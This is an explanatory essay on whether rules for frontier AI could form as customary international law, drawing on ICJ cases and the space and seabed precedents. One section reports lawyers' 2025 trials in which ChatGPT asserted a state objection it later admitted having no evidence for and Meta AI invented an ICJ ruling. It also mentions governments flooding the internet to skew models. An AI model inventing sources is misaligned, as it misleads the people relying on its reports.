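# Could binding rules on frontier AI arise as customary international law without a treaty?

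## What is customary international law, and what would a customary rule on AI say?

Customary international law consists of unwritten rules that bind states because states generally follow a practice and accept it as legally required. These rules need no signature or ratification. Many of the oldest rules between states began as custom, including the immunity of visiting heads of state and much of the law of war, which governments only later wrote into treaties. Whether rules on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) could develop the same way depends first on how lawyers distinguish a binding custom from a habit.

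### How states come to have legal obligations

The world has no legislature, so states take on most of their legal obligations through treaties or custom. A treaty is a written agreement that binds only the states that join it. Joining usually takes a signature and then ratification, the formal act of consenting to be bound. Custom requires neither. Once a customary rule exists, it binds all states, including those that had no part in making it, except those that clearly objected while it was forming and have kept objecting. Some customs, however, apply only among a limited group of states.

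The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the principal court of the United Nations, decides disputes between states that accept its jurisdiction. Article 38(1) of its Statute lists the law that the Court applies, including treaties and, in subparagraph (b), "international custom, as evidence of a general practice accepted as law".

Governments also produce many texts that are not legally binding. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) describes a continuum from hard law, such as statutes and treaties, to soft law, such as guidelines, recommendations, declarations and codes of conduct. Most international texts on AI are soft law, including the principles agreed in 2019 by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and the recommendation on AI ethics that UNESCO adopted in 2021. A state that ignores a soft-law text may lose some goodwill,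 but it has broken no law. A declaration can still contribute to custom, but its content becomes binding this way only once governments both follow it and regard it as law.

### Practice and opinio juris

The phrase in Article 38 contains two requirements. First, there must be a general practice, which covers what states do, say or deliberately refrain from doing. Second, states must accept the practice as law, which lawyers call *opinio juris*. This means that states follow the practice because they think the law requires, permits or forbids something, rather than because it is useful or polite.

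The standard guide to both requirements is the *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018), written by the International Law Commission, the UN expert body that codifies international law. The Commission took up the topic in 2012 and adopted the final sixteen conclusions in 2018. The UN General Assembly then took note of them and commended them to the attention of states, according to the Commission's summary of the work, *Identification of customary international law*. The conclusions are not a treaty, and their authority rests on how carefully the Commission worked and how states have received the result. There is little dispute about the basic test. Some writers have proposed dropping one of the two elements, but neither states nor courts have followed them.

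The Commission's example of practice without opinio juris is the red carpet. Governments all over the world reliably roll one out for visiting leaders, but no one thinks a host who failed to do so would violate international law. However common the practice becomes, it doesn't turn into a legal duty, because states don't follow it out of a sense of legal obligation.

A legal conviction that no practice supports also fails to create custom and is, in the words of the United Nations commentary, "mere aspiration". Suppose the General Assembly votes by a large majority that every state must publish the budget of its military AI programmes, and then no state does. The vote may be good evidence of what governments think the law is, or ought to be, but a resolution cannot create custom by itself.

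Both elements are present in the immunity of foreign states from national courts. In the *Jurisdictional Immunities* case, the ICJ found state practice in court judgments, legislation and the claims that states had made abroad. It found opinio juris in the way states explained themselves. States claiming immunity asserted a right to it, and states granting it acknowledged an obligation. The Commission insists on separate evidence for each element, so widespread conduct alone does not prove the legal belief. This is a real obstacle for AI, because a government may test advanced models out of prudence, or because voters expect it, without believing that international law requires it.

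### What "crystallization" means

Lawyers use the word "crystallize" in two senses when they discuss custom. In the wide sense, a custom crystallizes when an emerging practice becomes a binding rule. The Commission uses the word this way when it discusses objectors, the states that must object before a rule has crystallized if they want to stay outside it.

The narrow sense involves a written text. States have begun to follow a practice, but the rule is still vague or thinly supported. Negotiators then draft a treaty provision that defines the rule more clearly, and states generally come to follow that wording and accept it as law. Eventually states outside the treaty have the same obligation as those inside it. A resolution can play a similar part. The text alone does not establish the rule, so anyone asserting it must still show practice and opinio juris.

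Whether AI rules could arise without a treaty is a question about crystallization in the wide sense. The narrow sense is still relevant, because a custom could one day consolidate around a non-binding text on AI.

### Why custom reaches companies only through states

Private companies build most frontier models, but the kind of customary law discussed here does not bind them directly. It binds the state where a company operates, which must then regulate the company through legislation, licences, inspections or orders.

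Companies do not make custom either. The Commission considers the conduct of corporations, campaign groups and private individuals "neither creative nor expressive" of customary law. Their conduct counts only indirectly, when states endorse it or react to it. A safety procedure adopted by every AI laboratory would therefore not be state practice. If twenty governments then made the procedure compulsory, their statutes would be state practice, even though each applied only at home. Whether those governments believed international law required the statutes would be a separate question.

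### Why the question arises for AI

No global treaty governs frontier AI. Tallberg and colleagues describe several ways in which international rules on the technology could develop. States can reinterpret existing law to cover it, add provisions to existing agreements, or create new rules, either by treaty or through new state behaviour that becomes custom. The nearest thing to a general treaty is the Framework Convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which the Council of Europe (2024), a European human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened for signature in September 2024. The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories after Albania signed in June 2026, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, but not China or Russia. In October 2026 the Dutch government's treaty database, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework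 Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, showed that only the European Union had ratified the convention, in May, and that it had not entered into force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, so the European Union's counts towards the five but not the three. Once those requirements are met, the convention enters into force after a waiting period of at least three months.

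Even if the convention enters into force, it would not settle much about frontier models. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, traces the choice of a "framework" convention, which sets broad principles and gives states wide discretion in applying them, to a 2020 preparatory study. According to the study, detailed obligations might be premature, states would join a looser treaty more readily, and rigid rules might obstruct innovation. Stoyanova does not think that abstract wording in itself makes the obligations weak, but she finds that the negotiators lowered the level of protection during drafting, partly by deciding to regulate private actors only indirectly. Each party declares how it will deal with companies. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles to them, while Ukraine has opted for "other appropriate measures".

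The convention's exclusions are also wide, and they cover much of what worries people about frontier AI. The convention does not apply to national defence. Parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, and it mostly does not cover research on systems not yet available for use.

### Three candidate rules

A claim that custom requires "safe AI" would be impossible to check, because no one could say which conduct violated it. The Commission notes that states sometimes agree that a customary rule exists and still dispute its content, so the wording needs care from the start. Three rules are specific enough to test against what states do and say:

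1. **Testing.** States must ensure that frontier AI models are tested for severe risks before release.
2. **Disclosure.** States must promptly tell affected states about serious AI incidents.
3. **Weapons.** States must not use weapons that select and attack people without human control.

Being able to write these rules down does not make any of them established law. Older, more general duties may already govern some of the same conduct, but that is a separate question.

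**The testing rule** applies to the state with authority over the developer. "Release" means letting outsiders use the model, either as a service or by publishing the files needed to run it. "Severe risks" are risks of mass harm, for example from a model that substantially helps someone make a biological weapon or shut down a power grid. The developer or a government institute could run the tests. The state would be in breach if a company released a frontier model that nobody had tested for such risks and the state had failed to take reasonable measures to prevent this, for example because it had no law on the subject or never enforced the one it had. The state would not be in breach if a company deceived a competent regulator, because this is a duty of due diligence, which concerns the state's conduct rather than the result.

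The candidate rule is modest. It requires only that a model be tested, so a government could let a company release a model with alarming results and still comply. It also does not cover models that a company uses only internally. Even so, it goes further than the Council of Europe's convention, under which parties are to require testing before first use "where appropriate". A government that judges testing inappropriate for a given model can argue that it has complied with the convention, but it could not argue this under the candidate rule.

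**The disclosure rule** would require a government to warn affected states about an AI incident. An incident is an event in which an AI system causes or comes close to causing deaths, major damage or the disruption of essential services. A state is affected if the event has harmed or threatened its people, territory or infrastructure. Suppose a government learns that an AI agent run by a company on its soil has broken into a neighbouring country's hospital network. The government would breach the rule if the neighbour first heard of it from a newspaper two months later. A confidential call that same week would satisfy the rule, which doesn't require telling the public.

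Two of its terms are vague. The first is "promptly", which sets no specific time limit. Custom can contain numbers, but only where states converge on one. In the *Fisheries* case, the ICJ refused to recognise a ten-mile limit as a general rule because some states used it and others did not. The second is knowledge. If the duty covers only incidents that a government knows about, a government can avoid it by never requiring its companies to report. To be effective, the rule would therefore also have to make it a breach for a state not to set up reasonable means of finding out. The convention's nearest provision has parties exchange, as appropriate, "relevant and useful information" about significant effects of AI. It covers risks that emerge in research and in the private sector, but it sets no deadline and only encourages parties to involve states outside the treaty.

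**The weapons rule** would prohibit a state's forces from activating a weapon that then picks out and attacks a person with no human exercising control over that attack. A single such attack would breach the rule, and the state could not defend itself by showing that it had taken reasonable care, as it could under the testing rule. The rule forbids only use, so a state could develop, stockpile or sell these weapons without violating it. Because the rule protects people, it would not cover a system that shoots down incoming missiles. Whether it would cover a system that attacks tanks is less clear, since tanks usually have crews.

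Most of the difficulty lies in the words "human control", which could mean that a person must approve each target, or only that a commander chose the area and time and can call the weapon back. Two governments could both endorse the sentence and still disagree about nearly every weapon it might cover, so their support would not by itself show that they accept a common rule. The Council of Europe's convention does not help here because it excludes national defence.

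## What evidence would prove that a customary rule exists?

If one government accuses another of breaking the candidate testing rule and the other denies that the rule exists, the accuser has to show what states do and, separately, why they do it. Government lawyers argue about this mostly in diplomatic letters and only occasionally in court, using the same method in both. The International Law Commission set out that method in its sixteen conclusions, drawing heavily on ICJ judgments.

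Two governments can bind themselves to a rule by treaty, but their agreement that a rule is customary is not enough to prove that it is. In *Nicaragua*, a 1986 judgment on American support for rebels in that country, the two sides largely agreed on the customary rules about the use of force. The International Court of Justice held that it still had to check whether the practice of states confirmed them.

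### Which acts count as practice, and how many

The United Nations' International Law Commission counts the conduct of every branch of the state as state practice. Statutes, court judgments, military operations and diplomatic protests can all qualify, and none automatically outranks the rest. Most lawyers now accept that statements count as well as physical acts, though some have argued that only physical acts should. The conduct need not involve another country. The Commission's commentary includes administrative guidance to the private sector, so a ministry that instructs AI developers how to test their models is engaging in state practice even if all the developers are local.

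Inaction counts as evidence only when it is deliberate. A country abstains from autonomous weapons if it could field them and decides not to, but not if it lacks them because it cannot afford them. Even a country that abstains may do so for reasons that have nothing to do with law.

A state's conduct counts toward a custom only if other states know about it, because they cannot accept or reject something they know nothing about. The conduct need not be public. If an intelligence agency tests every new AI model for its usefulness in cyberattacks and tells no one, the tests contribute nothing to a custom of testing. They could contribute something if the agency described them confidentially to thirty other governments.

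A single state's practice can be inconsistent, and lawyers have to assess it as a whole. Greece's Supreme Court once ruled that a foreign state's immunity did not cover what its armed forces had done during a war. A special supreme court then took the opposite view, the government refused to enforce the first judgment, and the Supreme Court later changed its position. When Italy cited Greece to support an exception to immunity, the ICJ concluded that Greek practice as a whole contradicted Italy's argument. In a federation, the central government's practice usually carries more weight than that of the constituent states or provinces, so a California statute on AI would normally count for less than a federal one.

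International law sets no minimum number of states for a customary rule. The practice must be widespread, representative and consistent, and how much is enough depends on the subject. All states deal with foreign diplomats, so a rule about diplomats needs very broad support. Far fewer have a frontier AI developer on their territory, so a rule on testing frontier AI could perhaps rest on fewer examples. The states following the practice should include those most involved in the activity and others that have had an opportunity to apply the rule. They should also represent different regions and interests, which five allied governments with similar economies would not.

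To count as consistent, the practice must be virtually uniform, though not perfectly so. Lawyers also have to count support for each specific rule separately. If ten governments require tests for biological-weapons risks, ten others require an audit of the company's paperwork and another ten require only a published safety policy, then thirty governments regulate AI safety, but each rule has only ten supporters. The practice need not have lasted for any fixed period, although some time must pass.

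Most customs that bind only a limited group of states are regional, but the Commission sees no reason in principle why one could not develop among states with a common interest or activity. The countries that host frontier developers might be such a group. The test is stricter than for general custom in one respect, because every state in the group must have accepted the practice as law.

### What shows opinio juris

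The clearest evidence that a state accepts a practice as law is a public statement on its behalf that custom requires, permits or forbids the practice. Examples include a minister's statement in a UN debate and a diplomatic protest that calls another state's conduct unlawful. Military manuals and national court judgments can also help. So can the published opinions of a government's legal advisers, unless the government declined to follow them. But if a government follows a practice while declaring that no rule requires it, the practice may lose its value as evidence of a rule.

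Careful statements by senior ministers generally carry more weight than casual ones by junior officials. Conduct that goes against a state's interests is especially persuasive, because the state is unlikely to have acted for convenience. If a government delayed its leading AI company's most profitable model for three months and said that international law required the delay, that would probably be stronger evidence than dozens of speeches in favour of responsible AI.

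Lawyers must look for acceptance both among the states that follow the practice and among those in a position to react to it. The Commission asks for broad and representative acceptance, with little or no objection, but not unanimity.

### Why obeying a treaty or a statute proves little

A state that honours a treaty already has a legal reason to act as it does. It would probably act the same way whether or not a matching custom existed, so its behaviour does not show whether it also believes that custom binds it.

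National law raises the same problem. An inspector who examines an AI model because a statute requires it is obeying the legislature, and legislatures mostly pass statutes for domestic political reasons. To use a statute as evidence of opinio juris, a lawyer would need some sign that the government believed international law required it, such as a minister saying so when introducing the bill.

Better evidence comes from states that follow a treaty's terms without having joined it, and from members that apply those terms in their dealings with non-members. This evidence becomes scarcer as more states join, because fewer remain outside the treaty. The Commission treats near-universal membership as a strong indication that a customary rule exists, but it still looks for proof that states are not acting only because the treaty requires it.

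Repeating a clause in many treaties doesn't prove that it is a customary rule. A hundred bilateral agreements with the same clause could equally mean that governments already consider it law or that they needed the agreements because it was not.

### Silence and UN resolutions

A state's failure to object to a practice can count as acceptance, but only if the state knew about the practice, had the time and ability to respond, and had some reason to, usually because the practice affected its rights or interests.

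Suppose a country makes its own companies test their AI models. Other governments have little reason to comment, so their silence means little. Now suppose the country also bans foreign models that have not passed its tests. The foreign developers' governments now have a reason to complain. If they say nothing for years, their silence may show that they accept the country's right to impose the ban, but not that they think every state has a duty to impose one.

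UN General Assembly resolutions are useful evidence because nearly every state can vote on them. Lawyers look first at the wording, since a text declaring that states have a legal obligation is much better evidence than one that encourages them to act. They then consider the debates, governments' explanations of their votes, and the number of votes against. The Commission considers it unlikely that a resolution with negative votes or abstentions reflects custom. Adoption by consensus is not conclusive, since a government can go along with a text while stating that it disagrees with part of it.

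Governments often vote for political reasons, so the ICJ is cautious about inferring opinio juris from resolutions. A series of resolutions may show opinio juris developing over time, but state practice still has to match it.

### Fifteen boundaries in the North Sea

In *North Sea Continental Shelf*, the International Court of Justice (1969) applied these requirements to a supposed custom about dividing the seabed. West Germany had failed to agree on boundaries with Denmark and the Netherlands, its neighbours along the coast. Denmark and the Netherlands wanted to use equidistance, where every point on the boundary is equally far from the nearest points of the two countries' coasts. Because the German coast curves inward, the equidistance lines on both sides would have converged and left West Germany with a small share of the seabed.

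Article 6 of the 1958 Geneva Convention on the Continental Shelf required boundaries to follow equidistance unless the states agreed otherwise or special circumstances justified another line. Germany was not a party to the convention, but Denmark and the Netherlands argued that equidistance had become customary law and therefore bound Germany.

The Court first considered whether the convention had recorded a custom already emerging in 1958. It found that the Commission, which drafted the provision, had proposed equidistance with considerable hesitation and partly as an experiment. The convention also let states make reservations to Article 6, meaning they could join without accepting all of it, but forbade reservations to the first three articles. The Court inferred that the negotiators had not regarded equidistance as a general rule binding all states.

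The Court held that a custom could still have grown out of the convention afterwards, but only if the provision was of a "fundamentally norm-creating character", meaning that it could serve as the basis of a general rule of law. Equidistance might qualify in the abstract, but the judges doubted that it did as Article 6 framed it, because states had to seek an agreement first and use equidistance only if they failed, they still disagreed about what "special circumstances" meant, and they could make reservations. The Council of Europe's provision on testing AI "where appropriate" might face a similar objection, since it leaves so much to each government's judgment.

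The Court then turned to what states had done. It had heard of some fifteen cases in which states had drawn boundaries by equidistance or were planning to. They had agreed on most of them and drawn a few unilaterally. This was already after leaving out unreliable examples, such as boundaries between the three parties themselves. The Court suggested that even these fifteen were only a very small proportion of the boundaries that the world's states might need to draw, but it did not rest its decision on the number. It gave three reasons for discounting them:

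1. **Treaty membership.** More than half of the states concerned were parties to the Geneva Convention or soon became parties. They had presumably been applying the convention, so their conduct was no evidence of a separate custom.
2. **Unknown motives.** The remaining states were not applying the convention, but nothing showed that they felt legally obliged to use equidistance. The method had other attractions, and the Court found "not a shred of evidence" of a belief in a binding rule.
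3. **Different geography.** Almost all the boundaries ran between states on opposite shores. There, a line down the middle divides the seabed fairly evenly. Between neighbours on the same coast, an equidistance line can cut across the seabed in front of one of them. Only one example somewhat resembled Germany's position, and the states there had not finished drawing their boundaries.

These reasons overlap, and the Court did not count how many cases remained after each one. It stressed that even many more examples from states outside the convention would not have been enough without evidence of opinio juris. The judges held, by eleven votes to six, that Germany did not have to accept equidistance. The case for a customary rule would have been far stronger if neighbouring states outside the convention had repeatedly accepted unfavourable equidistance lines and said that the law required them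 to.

A similar calculation for AI testing would start with the countries that require tests. It would exclude those that were only carrying out a treaty, as well as laws that covered different models or risks. The last step would be to determine whether any of the remaining governments had acted because it thought international law obliged it to.

### Erratic practice and broken rules

Practice is rarely uniform, so a court has to decide whether the exceptions show that no rule exists or only that some states have broken one. The International Court of Justice's *Asylum Case* (1950) is the standard example of practice too erratic to support a custom. Victor Raúl Haya de la Torre, a Peruvian party leader accused of military rebellion, took refuge in the Colombian embassy in Lima in January 1949. Colombia argued that a regional custom among Latin American states gave it the right to decide,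 in a way that bound Peru, that the accusation was political and that he therefore qualified for asylum.

Colombia had to prove the custom, and its evidence was poor. It cited extradition treaties, which dealt with a different question, and agreements that did not contain the rule. At most eleven states had ratified the 1933 convention that did contain it. Colombia also listed many cases in which embassies had granted asylum and governments had respected it, but did not show that the embassies had exercised this particular right or that the governments had acted out of duty rather than political expediency. The Court found the practice and governments' official views too contradictory to discern any uniform usage.

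The judges also rejected Colombia's argument that Peru had to let the refugee leave the country safely. They accepted that embassies commonly asked for a safe-conduct at once and that governments often granted it. But both sides usually had their own reasons, because the ambassador did not want to house the refugee for long and the government was glad to see an opponent go abroad. Those interests were enough to explain the practice without a legal duty. Governments may likewise test AI models out of prudence, which would raise doubt about whether they believe the law requires it.

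In *Nicaragua*, by contrast, the International Court of Justice found that custom prohibited the use of force. It had to establish this because it could not apply the UN Charter directly. Although states had not always refrained from force, the Court held that their conduct only had to be generally consistent with the rule, provided that other states usually treated departures from it as breaches. A state that uses force but invokes an exception, such as self-defence, confirms the rule even if the defence is false.

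The two cases therefore differ not only in the number of exceptions but also in whether there was a settled standard to measure them against. The Court could find none in *Asylum*, whereas in *Nicaragua* states widely affirmed one and both parties accepted it. If a government allowed the release of an untested AI model, its response would matter for the same reason. Insisting that its company's tests had been adequate would lend some support to a testing rule, while denying that it owed anyone tests would weaken the case for one.

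### Nuclear weapons: fifty years of non-use

Prohibitions are harder to prove than duties to act, because states comply with them mostly by doing nothing. An earlier world court, the Permanent Court of International Justice, faced this problem in the *Lotus* case of 1927, about a criminal prosecution after a collision at sea. The judges held that even if states had rarely prosecuted in such circumstances, this would show only that they had often abstained. Proving a custom would require showing that they abstained because they felt a duty to.

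The International Court of Justice's *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996) applied similar reasoning to a question with much higher stakes. The General Assembly had asked for a non-binding advisory opinion on whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. No state had used one in war since 1945, and the Assembly had repeatedly passed resolutions declaring their use illegal. Opponents of the weapons argued that this record amounted to a customary ban.

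Nuclear-armed states replied that they had not used the weapons because the circumstances that might justify it had fortunately not arisen. Meanwhile, they and some of their allies continued to rely on deterrence, which depends on being ready to use the weapons. Many of the resolutions had also passed with substantial numbers of negative votes and abstentions. The International Court of Justice (1996) saw a "nascent *opinio juris*" in favour of a ban, but found that the continuing adherence to deterrence prevented a customary rule from emerging, despite five decades of non-use.

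All fourteen judges found that no law specifically authorised nuclear weapons, and eleven of them, with three dissenting, found that neither custom nor any treaty banned them completely. The Court's central finding was that using nuclear weapons would generally violate the law of armed conflict, but that it could not say whether this was still so in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this finding, and the president's casting vote decided it. The seven opponents disagreed among themselves, and included the three who thought that a complete ban already existed.

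The same difficulty could arise in proving a customary rule against using autonomous weapons on people. If armies refrained from such use but kept building the weapons and reserving the right to use them, their restraint would be weak evidence of the rule. Resolutions would help only if the states with these weapons supported them, or at least if few of those states voted against them.

### Do judges follow their own test?

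Judges do not always examine the evidence as strictly as they did for equidistance. In the same North Sea judgment, the International Court of Justice held that neighbouring states must negotiate their seabed boundaries in good faith and apply equitable principles. It traced these obligations to a 1945 proclamation by the American president Harry Truman and to ideas that had shaped the subject since. It examined them much less closely than it had examined the fifteen boundaries.

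*Nicaragua* is open to the same criticism. The Court found opinio juris against the use of force largely in General Assembly resolutions, other international declarations and statements by governments. In this part of the judgment, it did not survey how states had behaved in conflicts. In a few sentences, it accepted part of the Assembly's definition of aggression as custom. After discussing a handful of treaties among American states, it also held that a state may use force to defend another only if the victim asks for help. Critics of customary law have long complained that judges and scholars announce rules without doing the empirical work the official test requires.

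The Commission rejects changing the test, for example by relying on what states declare without also looking for practice. It argues in the United Nations commentary that requiring both elements ensures that lawyers identify only rules that actually exist. It does allow a court to cautiously deduce a specific rule from a broader one that practice already supports. It also points to cases in which the ICJ examined the evidence thoroughly, especially *Jurisdictional Immunities*.

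The defence persuasively describes what lawyers ought to do, but it does not show that courts usually do it. A court might derive a duty to test dangerous AI models from an older, broader duty to prevent harm, without counting how many states require tests. But a government that disliked the result could answer that the judges had skipped the evidence, and others might be convinced. The Commission accepts that the value of a judgment depends on the quality of its reasoning and on how states receive it.

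### Can language models do the survey?

Courts take shortcuts partly because the practice of nearly two hundred states is scattered across many languages and archives. Language models could in principle search far more of it than a human team could. International lawyers tried this in 2025 by questioning ChatGPT and Meta AI about several customary rules, some settled and some disputed.

The models did well on the settled questions. Both correctly answered that custom prohibits torture but not the death penalty. ChatGPT found a relevant Nigerian statute, the Anti-Torture Act of 2017. It also did not classify countries that retain the death penalty as persistent objectors, which are states exempt from a rule because they opposed it while it was forming. Its stated reason was that widespread disagreement prevents a rule from forming, so these countries have no rule to be exempt from. The exchange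 took less than forty minutes and produced more than forty pages of answers.

The models were much less reliable when the lawyers asked for evidence. ChatGPT wrote that Australia had objected to Peru's claim to a 200-nautical-mile territorial sea, but when questioned, it wrote that it had no evidence of this. It cited two Chinese court decisions as enforcing the ban on torture, although the courts may have overturned the convictions mainly because someone else had confessed. When asked for the views of a group of African, Asian and Latin American states on when a government is responsible for the acts of private groups, it cited only a document about protecting gay and transgender people in Africa, which contained no evidence of those views. Meta AI invented an ICJ ruling on the death penalty and misidentified *Nicaragua* as a 2001 decision of the US Supreme Court.

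The two systems also disagreed about whether the United States was a persistent objector. When a state joins a treaty with a reservation that the treaty doesn't allow, some lawyers would strike out the reservation and hold the state to the whole treaty. Meta AI classified the United States as a persistent objector to this approach, while ChatGPT answered that practice was too varied to identify a fixed rule.

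According to the Commission, the number of states needed to establish a customary rule cannot be fixed in the abstract. When ChatGPT was asked how many states would have to abolish the death penalty before custom prohibited it, it at first declined to give a number, then suggested roughly 75 to 80 per cent. Meta AI reported that some scholars would require 100 to 120 states and others only 50 to 70.

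These informal trials produced no overall error rate, and AI companies have since released far more capable models, which may invent fewer sources. A harder problem is that ChatGPT's answers described a method of checking practice and opinio juris, when it was predicting text from patterns in its training data. Campaign groups and scholars publish much more about international law than most foreign ministries do, so a model trained on this text may present their opinions as those of states. A government could try to exploit this by flooding the internet with documents that make a rule look established or doubtful.

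## How fast can custom form, and what does outer space show?

The modern test for custom sets no minimum period, so a customary rule could form about a technology only a few years old. Lawyers once expected a custom to be old, and some traced its authority to usage since time immemorial. A young custom still needs stronger evidence than an old one. In the North Sea case, the International Court of Justice accepted that a new rule could form quickly, but only if practice during that short time had been extensive and virtually uniform. That practice had to include the practice of specially affected states, meaning those most involved in the activity or most likely to be concerned by the rule.

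The two standard examples of custom forming quickly are the freedom to use outer space and a coastal state's right to the oil and minerals under its adjacent seabed. Both date from the middle of the twentieth century.

### Satellites and silence

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. It crossed dozens of countries every day without the Soviet Union asking their permission. An aircraft would have needed permission, because each state has sovereignty over the airspace above its territory. Governments took this seriously. The Soviet Union had protested about American spy balloons in 1956, and it shot down an American U-2 spy plane in 1960. But no government protested when Sputnik passed overhead, or when the first American satellite did a few months later.

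This silence counts as evidence because governments knew about the flights and had reason to object. Anyone with a shortwave radio could hear Sputnik, and the flights involved a right that states normally guarded. Governments also had time to consider their response, since both powers had announced plans in 1955 to launch satellites for an international year of scientific research.

The Americans had a particular reason to keep quiet, because they were developing reconnaissance satellites and wanted to fly them over the Soviet Union. Four days after the launch, Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, told President Eisenhower that the Soviets had unintentionally done the United States a good turn by establishing the freedom of space. The closest thing to a serious objection came in 1962, when the Soviets proposed that the UN condemn spying by satellite. They dropped the demand the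 following year, by which time they had their own spy satellites.

Meanwhile, the UN General Assembly began to write down principles. In *Peaceful Uses of Outer Space* (1961), known as resolution 1721, it unanimously commended two principles to states "for their guidance": international law applies in outer space, and outer space is free for all states to explore and use but not to appropriate. It also asked states to report their launches to the UN.

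Resolution 1962, adopted in December 1963, expanded these into a declaration of nine legal principles, again unanimously. The American representative, Adlai Stevenson, told the Assembly's political committee that the principles reflected international law as UN members accepted it. The Soviet representative promised to respect them if the vote was unanimous. At that time only the United States and the Soviet Union could launch satellites.

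One of the nine principles covers private companies. The Soviet Union wanted only governments to operate in space, while the United States wanted to leave room for business. They agreed to allow private activity, but each state is responsible for what its companies do and must authorise and continually supervise it. A customary rule on AI would have to reach private developers in the same indirect way, through obligations on states.

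The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 turned most of the declaration into binding treaty law and added obligations, including a ban on placing nuclear weapons in orbit. Well over a hundred states have joined it. Many space lawyers think the freedom of space was already custom by 1967. Manfred Lachs, who had chaired the UN's legal negotiations on space before becoming a judge, used it as an example in his dissent in the North Sea case. He argued that states had launched satellites without asking permission, others had not protested, and the freedom had become law within a remarkably short time.

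Since 1967, the treaty has bound most states active in space, so the evidence for a separate custom comes mainly from the ten years before it. The Court has never had to rule on whether such a custom exists.

### Cheng's "instant" custom

In his article "United Nations Resolutions on Outer Space: 'Instant' International Customary Law?" (Indian Journal of International Law, 1965), Bin Cheng, a professor of air and space law in London, asked whether the UN General Assembly's resolutions on outer space had themselves created binding rules.

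Cheng started from the fact that states both make international law and are bound by it. In his view, a custom is binding because states accept it as law. Their practice is only evidence of that acceptance, useful because governments seldom state their legal views plainly. If they do, a custom can form without years of practice, or perhaps without any. A unanimous resolution would not be binding in itself, but it could prove that every government already accepted the rule, and on Cheng's theory this acceptance was enough.

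Cheng concluded that the space resolutions did not bind UN members and so had not created "instant custom", which people who cite the phrase often forget. The resolutions' wording fits his conclusion. The 1961 text offers guidance, and the 1963 declaration provides that states "should be guided" by its principles, though governments that meant to declare existing obligations could have written "must".

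The International Law Commission rejected Cheng's theory in 2018, writing in its commentary that "there is no such thing as 'instant custom'". Its main reason was that the theory removes one of the two required elements, state practice. A practical objection is that a government can easily vote for a principle but may find it hard to follow when it is inconvenient, and until then nobody knows how many of the votes were sincere. Some space lawyers still defend a version of Cheng's view, because so few countries have been able to act in orbit that requiring widespread practice can seem unreasonable.

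Much of Cheng's argument still holds. The Commission sets no minimum period, and it accepts that a resolution can encourage a new practice or consolidate an emerging rule. It also allows lawyers to use the same official statements as evidence of both elements, provided they examine each element separately. If 150 governments announced in a single debate that international law required them to test frontier AI models, their statements would therefore be some evidence of both. But the governments would still have to make companies test their models, in broadly the same way, before a rule existed.

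The space resolutions fit the Commission's account better than they fit instant custom. By the end of 1963 the two powers had put well over a hundred satellites into orbit, and six years had passed without a protest about overflight. The ban on claiming territory had less practice behind it, since neither power could yet have occupied the Moon. One example came in 1959, when a Soviet probe carried emblems to the lunar surface and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, dismissed the suggestion that this gave his country ownership.

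### The seabed after 1945

In September 1945, President Harry Truman claimed US jurisdiction and control over the natural resources of the country's continental shelf, the shallow seabed that slopes away from the coast. Oil companies were learning to drill further from land, and rights beyond the narrow belt of coastal waters were unclear. Truman did not claim the sea above the shelf, so foreign ships could still sail there.

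Other governments copied the claim instead of contesting it. Mexico did so within weeks, and several Gulf rulers and Britain, acting for some of its Caribbean colonies, followed before the end of the decade. In 1951, an arbitrator deciding an oil dispute in Abu Dhabi found the doctrine still too unsettled to count as an established rule. States wrote it into the Geneva Convention on the Continental Shelf in 1958. In the 1969 North Sea case, the judges treated the coastal state's basic right as custom without much discussion, but refused to do the same for the method of drawing boundaries. The exact year the right became custom is debatable, but the process took roughly two decades.

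A bolder claim from the same period shows how opposition from affected states could slow a rule down. In 1947, Chile and Peru claimed both the seabed and the waters above it, out to 200 nautical miles. The United States formally protested the next year because its ships and fishing fleets used those waters. States eventually agreed on a weaker version, the exclusive economic zone, in which the coastal state controls the fish and other resources but foreign ships can still pass. The International Court of Justice recognised the zone as custom in 1985, nearly forty years after the first claims.

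### Why both rules formed quickly

Several conditions helped both rules:

1. **Few capable actors.** Only two countries could launch satellites before 1965. The seabed fits less neatly, because few countries had companies that could drill far offshore but any coastal state could issue a proclamation.
2. **Visible conduct.** Other governments could track satellites and read proclamations, so they knew what they were accepting.
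3. **Aligned interests.** Both space powers wanted to fly over each other, and nearly every coastal state stood to gain some seabed.
4. **A simple rule.** "Space is free for all" and "the coastal state owns the oil" each fit in a sentence. States have never agreed where airspace ends and outer space begins, but this hardly mattered because satellites flew so far above any aircraft.
5. **No objection from the leading powers.** The strongest states either started the practice or went along with it.

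These conditions come from two successes, and we cannot tell from those alone which condition mattered most. The rules are also an optimistic guide to AI because each mainly gave states a freedom or a resource. The ban on claiming the Moon was a restriction, but the two powers gave up little by accepting it because neither could have enforced a claim.

### The promise not to blow up satellites

A more recent attempt to make a rule for space had some of these advantages and not others. In a "direct-ascent" anti-satellite test, a government fires a missile from the earth at one of its own satellites. The Federation of American Scientists lists four countries that have done this: the United States, Russia, China and India. Fragments of the destroyed satellite can stay in orbit for years and endanger everyone's spacecraft. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban*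 (2022), a Russian test in November 2021 created at least 1,500 pieces large enough to track.

The following April, the United States promised not to conduct destructive tests of this kind and said it wanted this to become a new international norm. Canada and New Zealand were the first to follow, and Japan, Germany, Britain and South Korea had joined by October, according to the Arms Control Association's *Seven Countries Join ASAT Test Ban* (2022). The Secure World Foundation's *Multilateral Space Security Initiatives* (2023, since updated) counted 38 states by November 2024.

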